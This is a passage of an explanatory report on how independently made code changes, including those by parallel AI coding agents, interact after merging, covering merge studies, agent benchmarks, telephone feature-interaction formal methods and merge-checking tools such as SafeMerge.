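Data from human teams give an idea of how much a count of textual conflicts can miss. In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011), Brun, Holmes and colleagues repeated the merges developers had made in nine open-source programs, three of which had substantial test suites that the researchers could run.

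| Program | Merges | Textual conflicts | Clean, but did not build | Clean, but failed tests | Share of clean merges that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 | 2 | 53 | 5% |
| Perl | 185 | 14 | 7 | 51 | 34% |
| Voldemort (data storage) | 147 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 16% |
| Total | 1,694 | 266 | 24 | 109 | 9% |

A third of the 399 conflicts appeared only after a clean merge, so other conflicts can occur without a textual conflict first. The table shows that 133 of the 1,428 clean merges failed. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives 399 as the number of clean merges, which would mean that a third of them failed. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013), the journal version, repeats the error.

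Even 9% may overestimate how often changes interact, because Brun and colleagues counted every clean merge that failed its tests, without requiring that each side had passed alone. Xia and colleagues had to correct a similar flaw in their first grading method. On the other hand, tests miss some failures, and the rate varied widely between projects, from 5% to 34%.

If 9% of the 482 same-agent pairs that merged cleanly also failed, there would be about 45 failures in addition to the 119 textual conflicts. But a human merge often combines more work than two pull requests do. In the four programs where Brun and colleagues measured this, a clean merge combined 23 sets of changes on average, although the median was three. The 9% figure from human merges is a reason to build and test agents' clean merges, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many would fail.

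*BulkPR-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which models choose which pull requests in a queue to merge, and in what order. Merging each one only if it passes the public tests can still produce a combination that fails hidden safety checks. It can also leave out changes that work only together. The models handled a whole queue exactly right in only 8 of 324 runs.

### An illustration: two edits that remove a permission check

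In this invented example, a company's payroll website has a page that exports everyone's salary, and two checks protect it. A central filter lets only payroll staff open pages in the payroll section. The export function has its own check, which admits payroll staff and auditors. The other payroll pages rely on the filter alone.

Two agents start from this code with separate tasks. Agent A has to remove redundant code. It finds that the check in the export function never changes the outcome, because the filter already stops everyone except payroll staff, so it deletes the check. Agent B has to fix a complaint from the auditors, who can't reach the export page because the filter stops them. It confirms that the export function has its own check, then exempts the page from the filter.

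| Version of the code | Central filter | Check in export function | An ordinary employee asks for the salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Active | Active | Refused |
| With A's patch | Active | Removed | Refused |
| With B's patch | Exempts this page | Active | Refused |
| With both patches | Exempts this page | Removed | Receives the file |

The edits are in different files, so Git merges them without a warning. Each agent reasoned correctly about the code it had but relied on the check that the other removed. A test in which an ordinary employee requests the file would pass with either patch alone and fail on the merged code. Many projects mainly test that authorized people can get access, and those tests would all pass because payroll staff and auditors still receive the file.

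### Changes made one after another

Taking turns would give agent B a chance to notice that the check was gone, but agents also break code they can see. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and the code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests, and each stage's tests include all those from earlier stages.

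The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every new test in 55 stages (28.1%), but passed every new and old test in only 29 (14.8%). In the other 26 stages, the new work was fully correct but something from an earlier stage did not work. No model got through any problem without a failure.

The 26 stages can't all count as cases of a new change breaking an old feature. If an agent makes a mistake in the second stage and never fixes it, the same test fails in every later stage, even if the later changes are harmless. Measuring the damage done by each change would require counting only the tests that passed just before it and failed just after. The published solve rates don't separate these new failures from those carried over from earlier stages.

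Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code's structure changed. They gave each function a "mass" that grows with its length and with the number of separate paths through it:

mass = paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion here means the share of a program's mass in functions with more than ten paths. It rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-run projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly by adding nearly identical code for each of seven options. Instructions to avoid bloated code made the models' initial code cleaner, but in most cases didn't stop the decline.

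Erosion could plausibly make interactions more likely, because more features pass through the same few functions and a later edit can affect more of them, but the benchmark does not test this. The comparison with human projects is also rough, because each stage of the benchmark adds a substantial feature to a small program, while a step in a human project's history may be a minor edit to a large one.

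A change can also cause trouble by not fitting the code around it. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 336 changes for tasks from ten established projects. They used their own software to look for broken connections, such as new code that reads a setting the project never defines. It found 67 failures in 42 of the changes. Type checkers, which look for mismatched kinds of data, caught two of the failures, while tests, security scanners and simple text searches caught none.

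That 97% is a share of the failures that Mothukuri and Parizi's software could find, so it leaves out any fault that ordinary tests would catch but their software would not. They confirmed only 20 of the 67 by hand. For the rest, they refined the software until it stopped producing the false alarms they had noticed. Each case involves one AI-written change and existing code, so the study doesn't measure how often two AI-made changes clash. It does show that a change can fail to fit the surrounding code in ways that standard checks were not designed to detect.

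The researchers also ran the software on 43 real projects built largely or entirely with AI, and it reported 1,152 problems in 35 of them. The largest group was 474 imports of outside packages that the project had not declared or that did not exist. A detector for missing permission checks found nothing in either the projects or the 336 changes. It compares similar pages and flags one that lacks a check the others have, but most of the projects used a central filter instead of checks on each page. The detector would miss the payroll example for the same reason.

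Changes can also break each other when agents work at different times, because an agent may rely on something that was true when an earlier session checked it but no longer is. Suppose agent B starts a month after agent A and finds an old note saying that the export function checks permissions. If B trusts the note without rereading the function, the page loses its last check.

In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) tested whether agents notice when earlier findings go out of date. They generated seven pairs of programs, each with a reference program and a version of it in another language. Records from an earlier session listed 96 behaviours of the second program as matching the reference. A script then replaced the reference with a new one in which about 18 values had changed, two steps were swapped and three definitions were missing. No files were added or removed, and the second program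 still compiled. The agent had to identify the findings it could no longer rely on, typically about 17 of the 96.

Some sessions had no notes, some had written notes saying what the earlier session had checked and where, and some had records that tied each finding to the exact content behind it, so software could detect a change. Both false alarms and missed changes lower the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

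| Model | Written notes | No notes | Records tied to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are median scores over the seven pairs of programs. A note that someone had checked a behaviour did not help the smaller model. The larger model usually worked out what had changed by comparing the new reference with the program it was maintaining. That may be harder in a real project, where the relevant values are less tidy and the code may not fit into one session. Identifying what had changed did not guarantee a good repair. In one session, Haiku identified every outdated finding but then edited the program so badly that it failed all 576 tests.

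### A large team building one program

Agent teams on a single large project can run into both kinds of problem. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, so the clashes were evidently not severe enough to prevent a working result.

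They did become a limit, however. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Link* (2026), Carlini reports that he tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining weaknesses, but that new features and bugfixes "frequently broke existing functionality." According to a reader's summary, also titled *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, strictly enforced automatic tests then guarded against such breakage.

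The passage has only the word "frequently", not a rate, and it doesn't separate patches that conflicted with a teammate's simultaneous work from patches that broke older code. The problems came late in the project, when there was more existing behaviour to break, which fits the pattern in SlopCodeBench. But the later tasks may also have been harder in themselves.

### What data would give a true rate

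Xia and colleagues call for records of parallel work as it stood before review or repair, including the shared starting version, the separately written patches and the intermediate states. The pull-request studies fall short of this because they merged the last version of each pull request, which may already include repairs. A fuller record would keep each patch as the agent first finished it, even if people later rejected or abandoned it.

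Researchers could then draw pairs at random, apply both patches to the same starting version, and compare test results as in the STALE benchmark. They would also need new tests, written by someone who had read both requirements, because existing tests may never cover the combination. For changes made in sequence, they could run all the tests before and after each patch and count how many tests went from passing to failing.

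Random sampling alone would be expensive. If one pair in a thousand fails, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no failures at all. It would be more efficient to test a larger fraction of the pairs that have a file in common and then weight the results. With Subramanian and colleagues' figure of 7.4% for such pairs, the overall rate would be

r = 0.074 × r_shared + 0.926 × r_separate

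where r_shared and r_separate are the failure rates for pairs with and without a common file. If these were 5% and 0.1%, for example, the overall rate would be about 0.46%. A fifth of the failures would still come from pairs with no file in common, so researchers could not leave those pairs out. They would also have to report rates project by project, since a handful of busy projects supply most of the pairs.

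Failures that reach users need a different kind of record, one that includes which changes were involved and whether undoing any one of them fixes the problem, as it did with Wayne's spam bug. Without this information, an interaction between two patches is hard to tell apart from an ordinary mistake in the most recent one.

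## Did formal models find interactions before release?

A test can expose an interaction only after someone has combined the code and thought of a case that triggers it. Many telephone researchers hoped to find interactions earlier by using formal methods, in which they described features mathematically and had software search the descriptions for problems. Calder and colleagues found roughly four papers on formal methods for every two on other software engineering techniques and one on methods that act while features run. Researchers found interactions with formal methods, but mostly in small models, and most of their experiments used interactions engineers already knew about.

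### The central test

Many of these methods rely on one test, which Calder and colleagues write in roughly this form:

If F1 ⊨ p1 and F2 ⊨ p2, does F1 + F2 ⊨ p1 ∧ p2?

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∧ means "and". Each feature includes the base system, because a feature such as call forwarding does nothing without a call. Two features interact if F1 has property p1 without F2, and F2 has property p2 without F1, but the combination lacks at least one of those properties.

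In the earlier example of call screening, A has barred calls to C, while B forwards calls to C when B's line is busy. The two properties could be:

- p1: A never gets a connection to a number on A's list.
- p2: Anyone who calls B while B's line is busy gets a connection to C.

The table traces a call from A to B when B's line is busy and C's is free.

| Features present | What happens | p1 | p2 |
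|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | A hears the busy signal | True | Not required |
| Forwarding only | A reaches C | Not required | True |
| Both, and the exchange forwards the call | A reaches C | False | True |
| Both, and the exchange refuses to forward it | A does not reach C | True | False |

Each feature passes alone, but the exchange cannot handle this call in a way that satisfies both properties. Korver (1997) describes the same test with screening and a different service, which expands the number a caller has dialled. If that service expands the number too late, the screening feature may not recognise a barred number.

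Whether the test finds an interaction depends on how engineers word the properties. In *Automatic verification of any number of concurrent, communicating processes*, Calder and Miller (2002) studied a feature that forwards every call. Their property requires only that the exchange try to connect to the new number before the caller hangs up. If p2 were that weak, the exchange could forward A's call and try C's number before screening blocked the call. Both properties would be true and the test would find no interaction, even though A's call never connected.

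Unlike Au and Atlee's definition, this test counts a change in behaviour only if it violates a property that someone has written down. STALE's measure, Δ, uses the same idea with tests in place of properties. A test checks one run of a program, while a property has to hold on every run.

### Three ways to look for a failure

Calder and colleagues sort the formal methods into three families, according to whether engineers describe a feature's properties, its behaviour, or both.

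Methods that use only properties look for a logical contradiction. A program can derive from p1, p2 and the fact that A has called B's busy line both that A reaches C and that A does not. Engineers can make this check before anyone has designed the features, because it needs only a statement of what each feature should achieve. For the same reason, it misses interactions that come from how features work. For example, descriptions of what call waiting and three-way calling do for subscribers would probably not mention the bridge they share, so the two would look compatible.

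Methods that use only behaviour describe each feature as a state machine, which is a set of states, such as idle, dialling and ringing, and the events that cause a move from one to another. Software combines the machines and checks for general symptoms of trouble. One is deadlock, in which each feature waits for the other and nothing more can happen. Another is non-determinism, in which one event allows two different next steps, as when Bob's busy line triggered both call waiting and forwarding.

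Calder and colleagues think behaviour-only methods may be best suited to finding unpredicted interactions, because nobody has to guess beforehand which property will fail. But these methods would miss the forwarded call from A to C, which goes from dialling to conversation with no deadlock or ambiguous step and is wrong only because A did not want it. They can also raise false alarms. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* describes a mechanical check that marks every potentially critical spot, after which a person has to work out which ones matter.

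Methods that use both can apply the central test in full, often with a program called a model checker. The checker starts from the system's initial state and follows every possible event until it finds no new states. If a property fails on some path, the checker prints that path as a counterexample, so engineers can see how the failure happens. It can't find a violation of a property that nobody wrote, or a violation that depends on something the model leaves out.

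Most of these methods did not search every path. Calder and colleagues list ten that use both properties and behaviour, and only one performed full model checking. The others relied on simulation, random tests, partial searches or analysis by hand.

### The number of states

Researchers settled for partial searches because the number of states grows so fast. In a model of a telephone system, a state is a combination of what every phone is doing and which messages are waiting, so each extra phone multiplies the possibilities. Calder and Miller measured this growth by using the SPIN model checker to check the forwarding property with three phones and then with four. The last row of the table shows a version of the model that represents any number of phones.

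| Phones in the model | Stored states | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 7,000 | 0.3 MB | 2.8 seconds |
| Four | 420,000 | 16.1 MB | 80 seconds |
| Any number | 80,000 | 3.2 MB | 17.5 seconds |

The fourth phone had no features, but adding it multiplied the number of states by 60. At that rate, six phones would produce about 1.5 billion states. Calder and Miller sometimes needed as many as six phones to cover every way two features could overlap.

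They avoided this growth by replacing all the phones outside the features under study with a single artificial phone that can, at any moment, send the others any message an ordinary phone could send. Outside phones can affect the rest of the system only through messages, so a property that holds whatever the artificial phone sends also holds for any number of ordinary phones.

With this model, they found an interaction between two instances of call forwarding. User 1 forwards all calls to user 2, and user 2 forwards all calls to user 0. When user 0 rings user 1, the property requires an attempt to reach user 2, but the exchange sends the call back to user 0. Connecting a caller to his own phone helps nobody, so this result is wrong whatever the users' reasons for turning on forwarding, unlike in Zave's examples of chained forwarding, where those reasons matter.

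A result for four phones proves nothing about five without an argument like the one about messages. In *A generic approach for the automatic verification of featured, parameterised systems*, Miller and Calder note that no procedure can settle such questions for every system. They extended the method so that the outside phones could also have features, provided the features met certain conditions. Eight of the nine telephone features they classified met them, including call screening and call forwarding. The exception was "return when free", which sometimes acts because a phone has the feature itself and sometimes because the phone at the other end has it.

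In *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties*, Calder and Miller (2006) also faced an explosion in the number of cases. For each pair of features and each property, someone has to decide which user has which feature and who calls whom. They reduced the work by shrinking the models, reusing results for cases that differed only in the users' labels, and automating the analysis with scripts.

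Even so, writing accurate models of 300 features was probably a bigger obstacle to checking pairs than computer time. At 80 seconds per check, checking every pair would take about six weeks on Calder and Miller's 2002 workstation. Checking every group of three would take about 11 years, which helps to explain why most formal analyses stopped at pairs.

### Missing and misleading descriptions

In *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services?*, Calder (1998) lists several reasons why accurate models were hard to get, including missing specifications and old, undocumented software. Where a specification existed, it described what a service should do, which could be very different from what the service did.

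Some researchers built their models by observing a working system. This helps when documents are missing, but the model then covers only the behaviour the researchers saw. A proof about any model is useful only if the model matches the exchange.

A model's level of detail also affects what a checker can find. A description of call forwarding might explain where the call goes but not who pays for it, so a checker can't tell whether the caller's bill should stay the same. Logicians call the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged the frame problem. Too much detail can create false conflicts, because two models can clash over an incidental choice that isn't part of the real features.

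Writing the descriptions was useful in itself. Many researchers reported that they had to settle ambiguous points about a feature to describe it. Calder and colleagues cite Hoover and Rochefort's remark that "accidental" correctness is a major cause of interactions. A feature can be accidentally correct when it works only because nothing in the current system exposes its hidden assumption. The bulk price update in the earlier example was correct in this way until another agent added a cache.

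Coding agents' patches come with source code, so missing specifications are less of a problem for tools that can analyse code directly. But someone still has to state what the program should do, because the source code only shows what it does.

### When a new feature cancels an old truth

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never cancels a conclusion that already followed from the others. Adding a feature is not monotonic, because it nearly always changes something the base system used to do.

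Hay and Atlee (2000), in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions*, write features as rules, which makes the difficulty easy to see. In their basic telephone service, when the exchange analyses a dialled number, one rule is to request a connection if the number is in service. Screening adds a rule for the same moment, which is to end the call and send the caller an error message if the number is on the caller's list.

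Before screening existed, engineers could conclude that dialling a working number always leads to a connection request, but screening makes that conclusion false. A checker that treats the original dialling rule and the screening rule as plain statements will find a contradiction whenever a barred number is in service. It will therefore report that screening conflicts with ordinary telephone service, even though screening is meant to change that service.

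Calder and colleagues credit Velthuijsen with first describing this problem. Velthuijsen proposed using non-monotonic logics, in which a new statement can cancel an old conclusion. Most researchers kept to ordinary logic and worked around the problem.

One of these was Hall's division of each feature's model into a foreground and a background. Roughly, the foreground is what the feature is meant to do, and the background is the ordinary behaviour around it. For example, a model of call forwarding may include the ordinary rule that a call to a free line makes the phone ring. Screening contradicts this rule whenever it blocks a call, but engineers can set the clash aside as spurious because it is between screening's foreground and forwarding's background. A clash between two foregrounds, such as "connect the caller to C" and "never connect A to C", deserves attention. Calder and colleagues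 report that the distinction let Hall rule out many spurious interactions, and they consider it a good example of formal work explaining something researchers had poorly understood.

The division could also hide a real interaction if engineers put the wrong things in the background. Suppose the screening model's foreground blocks A from dialling C, and its background assumes that a call always reaches the number dialled. Bredereke blames that assumption for the failure of screening. Forwarding contradicts only the background, so a checker that ignores such clashes would not report that A's call can be forwarded to C. It would catch the problonly if the foreground forbade any connection from A to C, however the call got there.

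### What the checks found in practice

The best-known use of these methods on a commercial product was Holzmann and Smith's work on PathStar, an access server made by Lucent. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes how a system called FeaVer checked a significant part of PathStar's call-processing software. FeaVer kept a database of feature requirements and the latest check result for each. An engineer could start a check from a web browser, and a model checker ran in the background. If the software violated a requirement, FeaVer displayed either a chart of the messages involved or a step-by-step trace through the source code.

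Those traces reduced the gap between model and product because engineers could use them to find the code that had to change. Checks were also easy to repeat, so engineers could update the results as the software changed. But a violated requirement may come from an ordinary mistake in one feature rather than an interaction, and engineers can tell the difference only by checking whether that feature meets the requirement on its own.

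The software was also fairly small. *Software Model Checking in Practice* mentions several projects that each covered at most a few thousand lines of code, including a network server checked with FeaVer. It then describes model checking a much larger program, the Lucent call-processing library that ran on every base station in one type of mobile network. Model checking could therefore handle some real telephone software, although a larger program doesn't necessarily combine more features.

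Contests gave researchers a chance to look for interactions that they did not already know. Six contestants entered the 1998 contest, whose rules appear in *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). The organisers published ten features in February and gave contestants five months to analyse them. The contestants then received two more features and had until 1 August, just over two weeks, to find interactions among all 12. Ten features form 45 pairs, and the two additions brought 21 more, so the short deadline tested whether a method could handle new features without repeating the whole analysis.

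A second contest took place in 2000. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000) wrote its instructions, *Second Feature Interaction Contest (Contest Instructions)*. Calder and colleagues say that entrants in the two contests found unexpected interactions. This is better evidence than rediscovering the benchmark's examples, but they credit "a number of approaches" and do not single out formal methods. According to Bredereke, people from industry wrote the contest features, which were realistic but of manageable size. The results therefore show that analysing descriptions can find unexpected interactions among a dozen features, but not that it would work for an exchange with hundreds.

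In 1998 Calder saw little evidence that formal methods uncovered unknown interactions. Four years later, Calder and colleagues still found that most experiments were small and based on known cases, with PathStar as an exception. They concluded that formal methods seemed promising but had not yet clearly helped solve the problem. They thought the work had contributed more to understanding the problem, particularly by showing that adding features is non-monotonic. They may have underestimated the practical benefit, since companies were reluctant to discuss their methods.

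Calder recommended modelling the critical or poorly understood parts of a system instead of trying to describe the whole. She also wanted researchers to experiment on their models. Much of the earlier work had used models to confirm interactions that people expected, but an engineer about to release a feature needs to find the unexpected ones.

### Checking each part against its assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers draw conclusions about a whole system by checking its parts separately. For each part, they write down what it guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. They then prove that the guarantee holds whenever the assumption is true, and that the other parts make the assumption true.

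Checking parts one at a time avoids much of the growth in states if it works. Three parts with 1,000 states each can form up to a billion combinations, but checking them separately involves about 3,000 states, plus any needed to represent the assumptions about the other parts.

The two patches in the payroll example show how an assumption can fail:

| Patch | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
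| A deletes the check in the export function | Only payroll staff receive the salaries | The central filter covers the export page |
| B exempts the page from the filter | Only payroll staff and auditors receive the salaries | The export function checks permissions |

Each patch makes the other's assumption false. An engineer could find this by comparing each patch with the other's assumption, without building or running the merged program.

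Knowing which assumptions to write down is difficult. The designers of call screening would have had to state that a call always reaches the number dialled, before any feature made that untrue. Agents may have an advantage if they record what they check while making a change. Agent B confirmed that the export function had its own check, and a record of that could have become a written assumption.

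Assumptions can also be circular, with each part relying on the other's guarantee. This is sound for guarantees that something bad will never happen, if each part meets its guarantee at every step as long as the other has met its own at all earlier steps. Neither part can be the first to violate its guarantee, so both guarantees always hold. For example, two features can safely share a bridge if each guarantees never to take it while the other is using it.

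The same reasoning fails for promises that something good will eventually happen. Suppose two agents each promise to merge the code eventually if the other merges first. If neither ever merges, both have kept their promises, but the work never gets done.

### Secrecy can fail even when each part is safe

Some properties, such as secrecy, are harder to preserve because they cannot be checked one run at a time. In an invented example, a program stores a secret digit, s, and two agents change the program.

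Agent A adds a feature that publishes the digit s in disguised form. The program draws a random digit, r, and publishes the last digit of s + r. A trusted partner receives r privately and can use it to work out s. Agent B wants tests to give the same result every time, so it changes the random-number function to always return 0.

With only A's patch, a published 7 could mean that s is 7 and r is 0, that s is 6 and r is 1, and so on. All ten possible secrets are equally consistent with the published number, so an outsider learns nothing. With only B's patch, the program publishes nothing, but with both patches it publishes the secret.

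Every run of the merged program could also have happened with A's patch alone, if r had been 0. Any property that holds on every run of A's version therefore still holds after the merge. For instance, the program still publishes a single digit, and the partner can still recover s. But secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs. For any number an outsider sees, other possible runs must publish the same number with a different secret, and B's patch removes those runs. A change can therefore break secrecy only by removing possible runs, whereas call forwarding broke screening by adding a new kind of call.

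A checker that examines each run separately will miss this leak, even if it covers every run. To find the leak, a checker has to compare runs with different secrets. For example, an engineer could run the program many times with s = 3 and many times with s = 8, and count how often each digit appears. The two sets of counts would look alike with A's patch alone, but with both patches, one set would contain only 3s and the other only 8s.

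## Can tools tell whether two code changes interfere?

Researchers studying telephone features often checked them against written properties. Patches rarely come with these, but a tool can compare four complete programs: the base version, the base with each patch alone, and the merged code. Researchers have built such tools since the 1980s. The tools find real conflicts, but some miss most of them and others reject safe merges.

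### Using the base version as a reference

*Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (1989) explains that Horwitz, Prins and Reps first considered checking merges against specifications. Suppose patch A guarantees result Q_A for every input that meets condition P_A, and patch B guarantees Q_B for every input that meets P_B. A correct merge must keep both guarantees, much as a telephone system that combined two features had to keep the properties of both. This is impossible if some input meets both conditions but the two results contradict each other, for example if one patch guarantees a list in ascending order and the other guarantees it in descending order.

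They rejected this approach because programmers did not normally write specifications, and because a tool that had to invent a program satisfying two specifications would face problems that no algorithm can solve in general.

They decided to compare behaviour with the base version instead, on the assumption that every change in behaviour is deliberate and everything else should stay the same. For each input and each final value, the rule is:

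- If patch A gives a different value from the base, the merged program must give A's value.
- If patch B gives a different value from the base, the merged program must give B's value.
- If the base and both patches agree, the merged program must agree with them.

The patches interfere if the base, A and B all give different values for the same variable.

This rule covers the payroll example, in which two harmless edits together let any employee download everyone's salary. The base version, patch A and patch B all refuse an ordinary employee's request, so the merged version must refuse it too. The rule applies even if nobody has written a property about salaries.

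### A worked example

A tool cannot run a program on every possible input, so Horwitz and colleagues looked at which statements can influence which others. Their example adds the numbers from 1 to 10:

```
sum := 0
x := 1
while x < 11 do
    sum := sum + x
    x := x + 1
end
```

Patch A also multiplies the numbers together, by setting `prod := 1` at the start and adding `prod := prod * x` to the loop. Patch B adds `mean := sum / 10` after the loop. The algorithm then works as follows:

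1. For each statement and final value, it collects every statement that can influence the result, directly or through others. This collection is called a slice.
2. It compares the slices in each patched program with those in the base. Patch A has new slices for its two `prod` statements and the final value of `prod`. Patch B has new slices for its `mean` statement and the final value of `mean`.
3. It combines these new slices with the slices that are the same in all three programs.
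4. It checks that each patch's new or changed slices are still the same in the combination.
5. It tries to arrange the statements into a working program.

A and B pass, because `prod` does not influence `mean` or the other way round. But suppose patch C changes the calculation of the sum by adding a line to the loop, just after `sum := sum + x`:

`if sum > 5 then sum := sum + 1`

This line is now in the slice for `mean`, although it was not there in patch B, so the algorithm reports that B and C interfere.

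| Version | Sum | Product | Mean | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55 | – | – | |
| Patch A | 55 | 3,628,800 | – | |
| Patch B | 55 | – | 5.5 | |
| Patch C | 63 | – | – | |
| A and B merged | 55 | 3,628,800 | 5.5 | Accepted |
| B and C merged | 63 | – | 6.3 | Rejected |

Whether 6.3 is wrong depends on what B's author wanted. If `mean` should be the average of the numbers from 1 to 10, patch C has broken it. If it should be a tenth of whatever the sum is, 6.3 is correct and the interaction is wanted. The code is the same in both cases, so the algorithm can only report that the value has changed.

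### Why the check rejects some safe merges

No algorithm can always tell whether an edit changes a program's behaviour. For example, a patch might set `sum` to zero whenever a formula applied to the user's whole-number inputs equals zero. The patch can change behaviour only if such inputs exist, and no algorithm can determine this for every formula.

A checker that always gives an answer must therefore make mistakes. Horwitz and colleagues chose to allow only false alarms, so their algorithm treats every computation that might have changed as changed. This let them prove that if the algorithm accepts a merge, the merged program finishes and follows the three-part rule on every input for which the base and both patched programs finish.

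False alarms are easy to produce. Suppose patch D replaces the repeated addition with the formula 10 × 11 / 2, which also gives 55. Merging D with B is safe because the mean is still 5.5. But the slice for `mean` now contains different statements, so the algorithm rejects the merge. Yang, Horwitz and Reps describe this weakness in *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations* and offer an algorithm that can accept such rewrites, though no algorithm could recognise all of them.

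The 1989 algorithm also worked only for a very small programming language with simple variables, assignments, conditions and loops. The language had no functions, so the algorithm could not have handled the payroll website.

### Proving that a merge is safe

*Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri, 2018) applies much the same rule to real Java programs. Its tool, SafeMerge, checks a merge that a person or another tool has already made.

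In one of their examples, two developers fix the same bug by adding 1 to a variable, but in different places. If the variable starts at 0, each patched program gives 1, but the merged program gives 2. This breaks the rule because both patches changed the value to 1. A standard merge tool accepted the merge without a warning.

SafeMerge first separates the code that all four versions share from the code that differs. It treats the shared code as an unknown function that gives the same outputs for the same inputs in every version, so it doesn't need to analyse the details. It analyses the differing code precisely, by building a program that represents all four versions side by side. In loops, it looks for relationships that hold on every pass, such as a variable always having the same value in the base and patch B. A logic solver then checks whether these facts imply the rule.

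For example, a method in the RxJava library runs queued actions until a given time. Patch A moved the clock update to after the loop, and patch B made the method skip cancelled actions. SafeMerge proved that in the merged version the clock matches A's, the effects of the actions match B's, and the queue is the same as in the original, A and B.

Sousa and colleagues tested SafeMerge on 52 merges from nine Java projects, all with edits to the same method on both sides. It verified 39 and gave warnings for 13, averaging about half a second per merge. They checked the warnings by hand and found that 11 of the merges broke the rule and two were false alarms.

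A broken rule is not always a bug, however. Eight of the 13 warnings concerned merges with textual conflicts, which a developer had probably resolved by hand. In one of these merges, both patches had loosened the same condition in different ways and the final version kept only one of the changes, perhaps on purpose. SafeMerge warned about five of the 38 merges without a textual conflict. Two of those warnings were the false alarms, which leaves three merges that developers needed to look at.

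SafeMerge is fast partly because it analyses only the class that contains the edited method. Its proofs assume that methods in other classes have not changed, so it would probably miss the payroll bug, where the edits are in different files. It also does not support renamed methods or changed parameters, so it cannot analyse many of the failures in the STALE benchmark.

### Looking for conflicts with generated tests

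Testing doesn't require a proof, and a failing test gives developers a concrete example to examine. In *Detecting Semantic Conflicts Via Automated Behavior Change Detection*, Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2020) used tools that write tests automatically by trying sequences of method calls and recording the results. These tests show how a version of the code behaves, whether or not that behavior is correct. The researchers treated each test as a partial specification of the patch it came from.

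*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023), by the same group, sets out rules for comparing the results on all four versions. The usual patterns are:

| What the merge has lost | Base | Patch A | Patch B | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An effect of patch A | Fails | Passes | Either | Fails |
| An effect of patch B | Fails | Either | Passes | Fails |
| Behaviour that both patches kept | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

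An example of the last pattern, adapted from a real merge, resembles the payroll bug. A method for cleaning up text removed extra spaces twice, once directly and once through another method. Two developers noticed the redundancy and each deleted a different call, so the merged code no longer removed extra spaces. A test that cleans a text with two spaces in a row passes on the original and on each developer's version but fails on the merged one.

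The other patterns use tests that Δ, STALE's measure, excludes because they fail on one of the patches alone. Running such a test on the base as well shows that the other patch introduced the behaviour and the merge lost it. In HikariCP, a library that manages database connections, one patch made the connection count depend on a variable and the other changed that variable's starting value. A generated test expected 10 connections and passed with the second patch alone, but the base gave 12 and the merged code gave −30.

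New functions remain a problem because tests of them cannot run on the base version. A test of the bulk price update would end in an error there, and the rules exclude tests that end in an error instead of an ordinary failure, so the tool would probably miss the stale price. The tool also generates tests only when both patches have changed the same method, constructor or field.

The generated tests caught less than a third of the conflicts in each study. The first study's web page, *semantic conflicts testing*, lists 40 pairs of changes, 15 of them with conflicts. The tests exposed 4 of the 15, and the group's summary, *Semantic Merge Tools*, reports no false alarms. In the larger study, *Detecting semantic conflicts with unit tests* (2024), four test generators together found 9 of 29 conflicts among 85 pairs and raised three false alarms, two of them from tests whose results varied between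 runs.

Da Silva and colleagues found that they could expose 13 of the 20 missed conflicts by editing the generated tests. In one case, both patches wrote messages to the same log, but the test checked only that the log existed. Other tests never reached the conflicting code, for example because that code needed a working database connection.

The study also compared its test-based tool with SafeMerge on 21 pairs. The reported percentages imply that SafeMerge found two of three conflicts and raised five false alarms, while the test-based tool found one conflict and raised no false alarms. Three conflicts are too few to rank the tools, but the difference fits their designs. SafeMerge warns when it can't prove that a merge is safe, while the test-based tool warns only when it has a failing test.

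A failing test can still be misleading. Suppose variables x and y both start at 0, patch A sets x to 1, and patch B sets y to 1. A test generated from A might check that x is 1 and y is 0. It fails on the base, passes on A and fails on the merged code, which counts as a conflict under the rules even though the merge kept both changes. The researchers saw no such case in their sample.

### Tests written by language models

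A language model might write better tests because it can read the code and a description of each change. Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025), in *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, added Code Llama 70B, an open-weight model, to the same tool and tried it on 79 of the earlier pairs, including all 29 conflicts. They tried eight combinations of settings. The model received the changed method and, in some prompts, details of its class or a summary of both patches.

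| Source of the tests | Conflicts found | False alarms | Time to write tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential EvoSuite, a test generator | 6 | 0 | 2 hours |
| EvoSuite, a test generator | 5 | 1 | 6 hours |
| Code Llama, best single setting | 3 | 0 | 23 hours |
| Code Llama, all eight settings | 5 | 0 | 133 hours |

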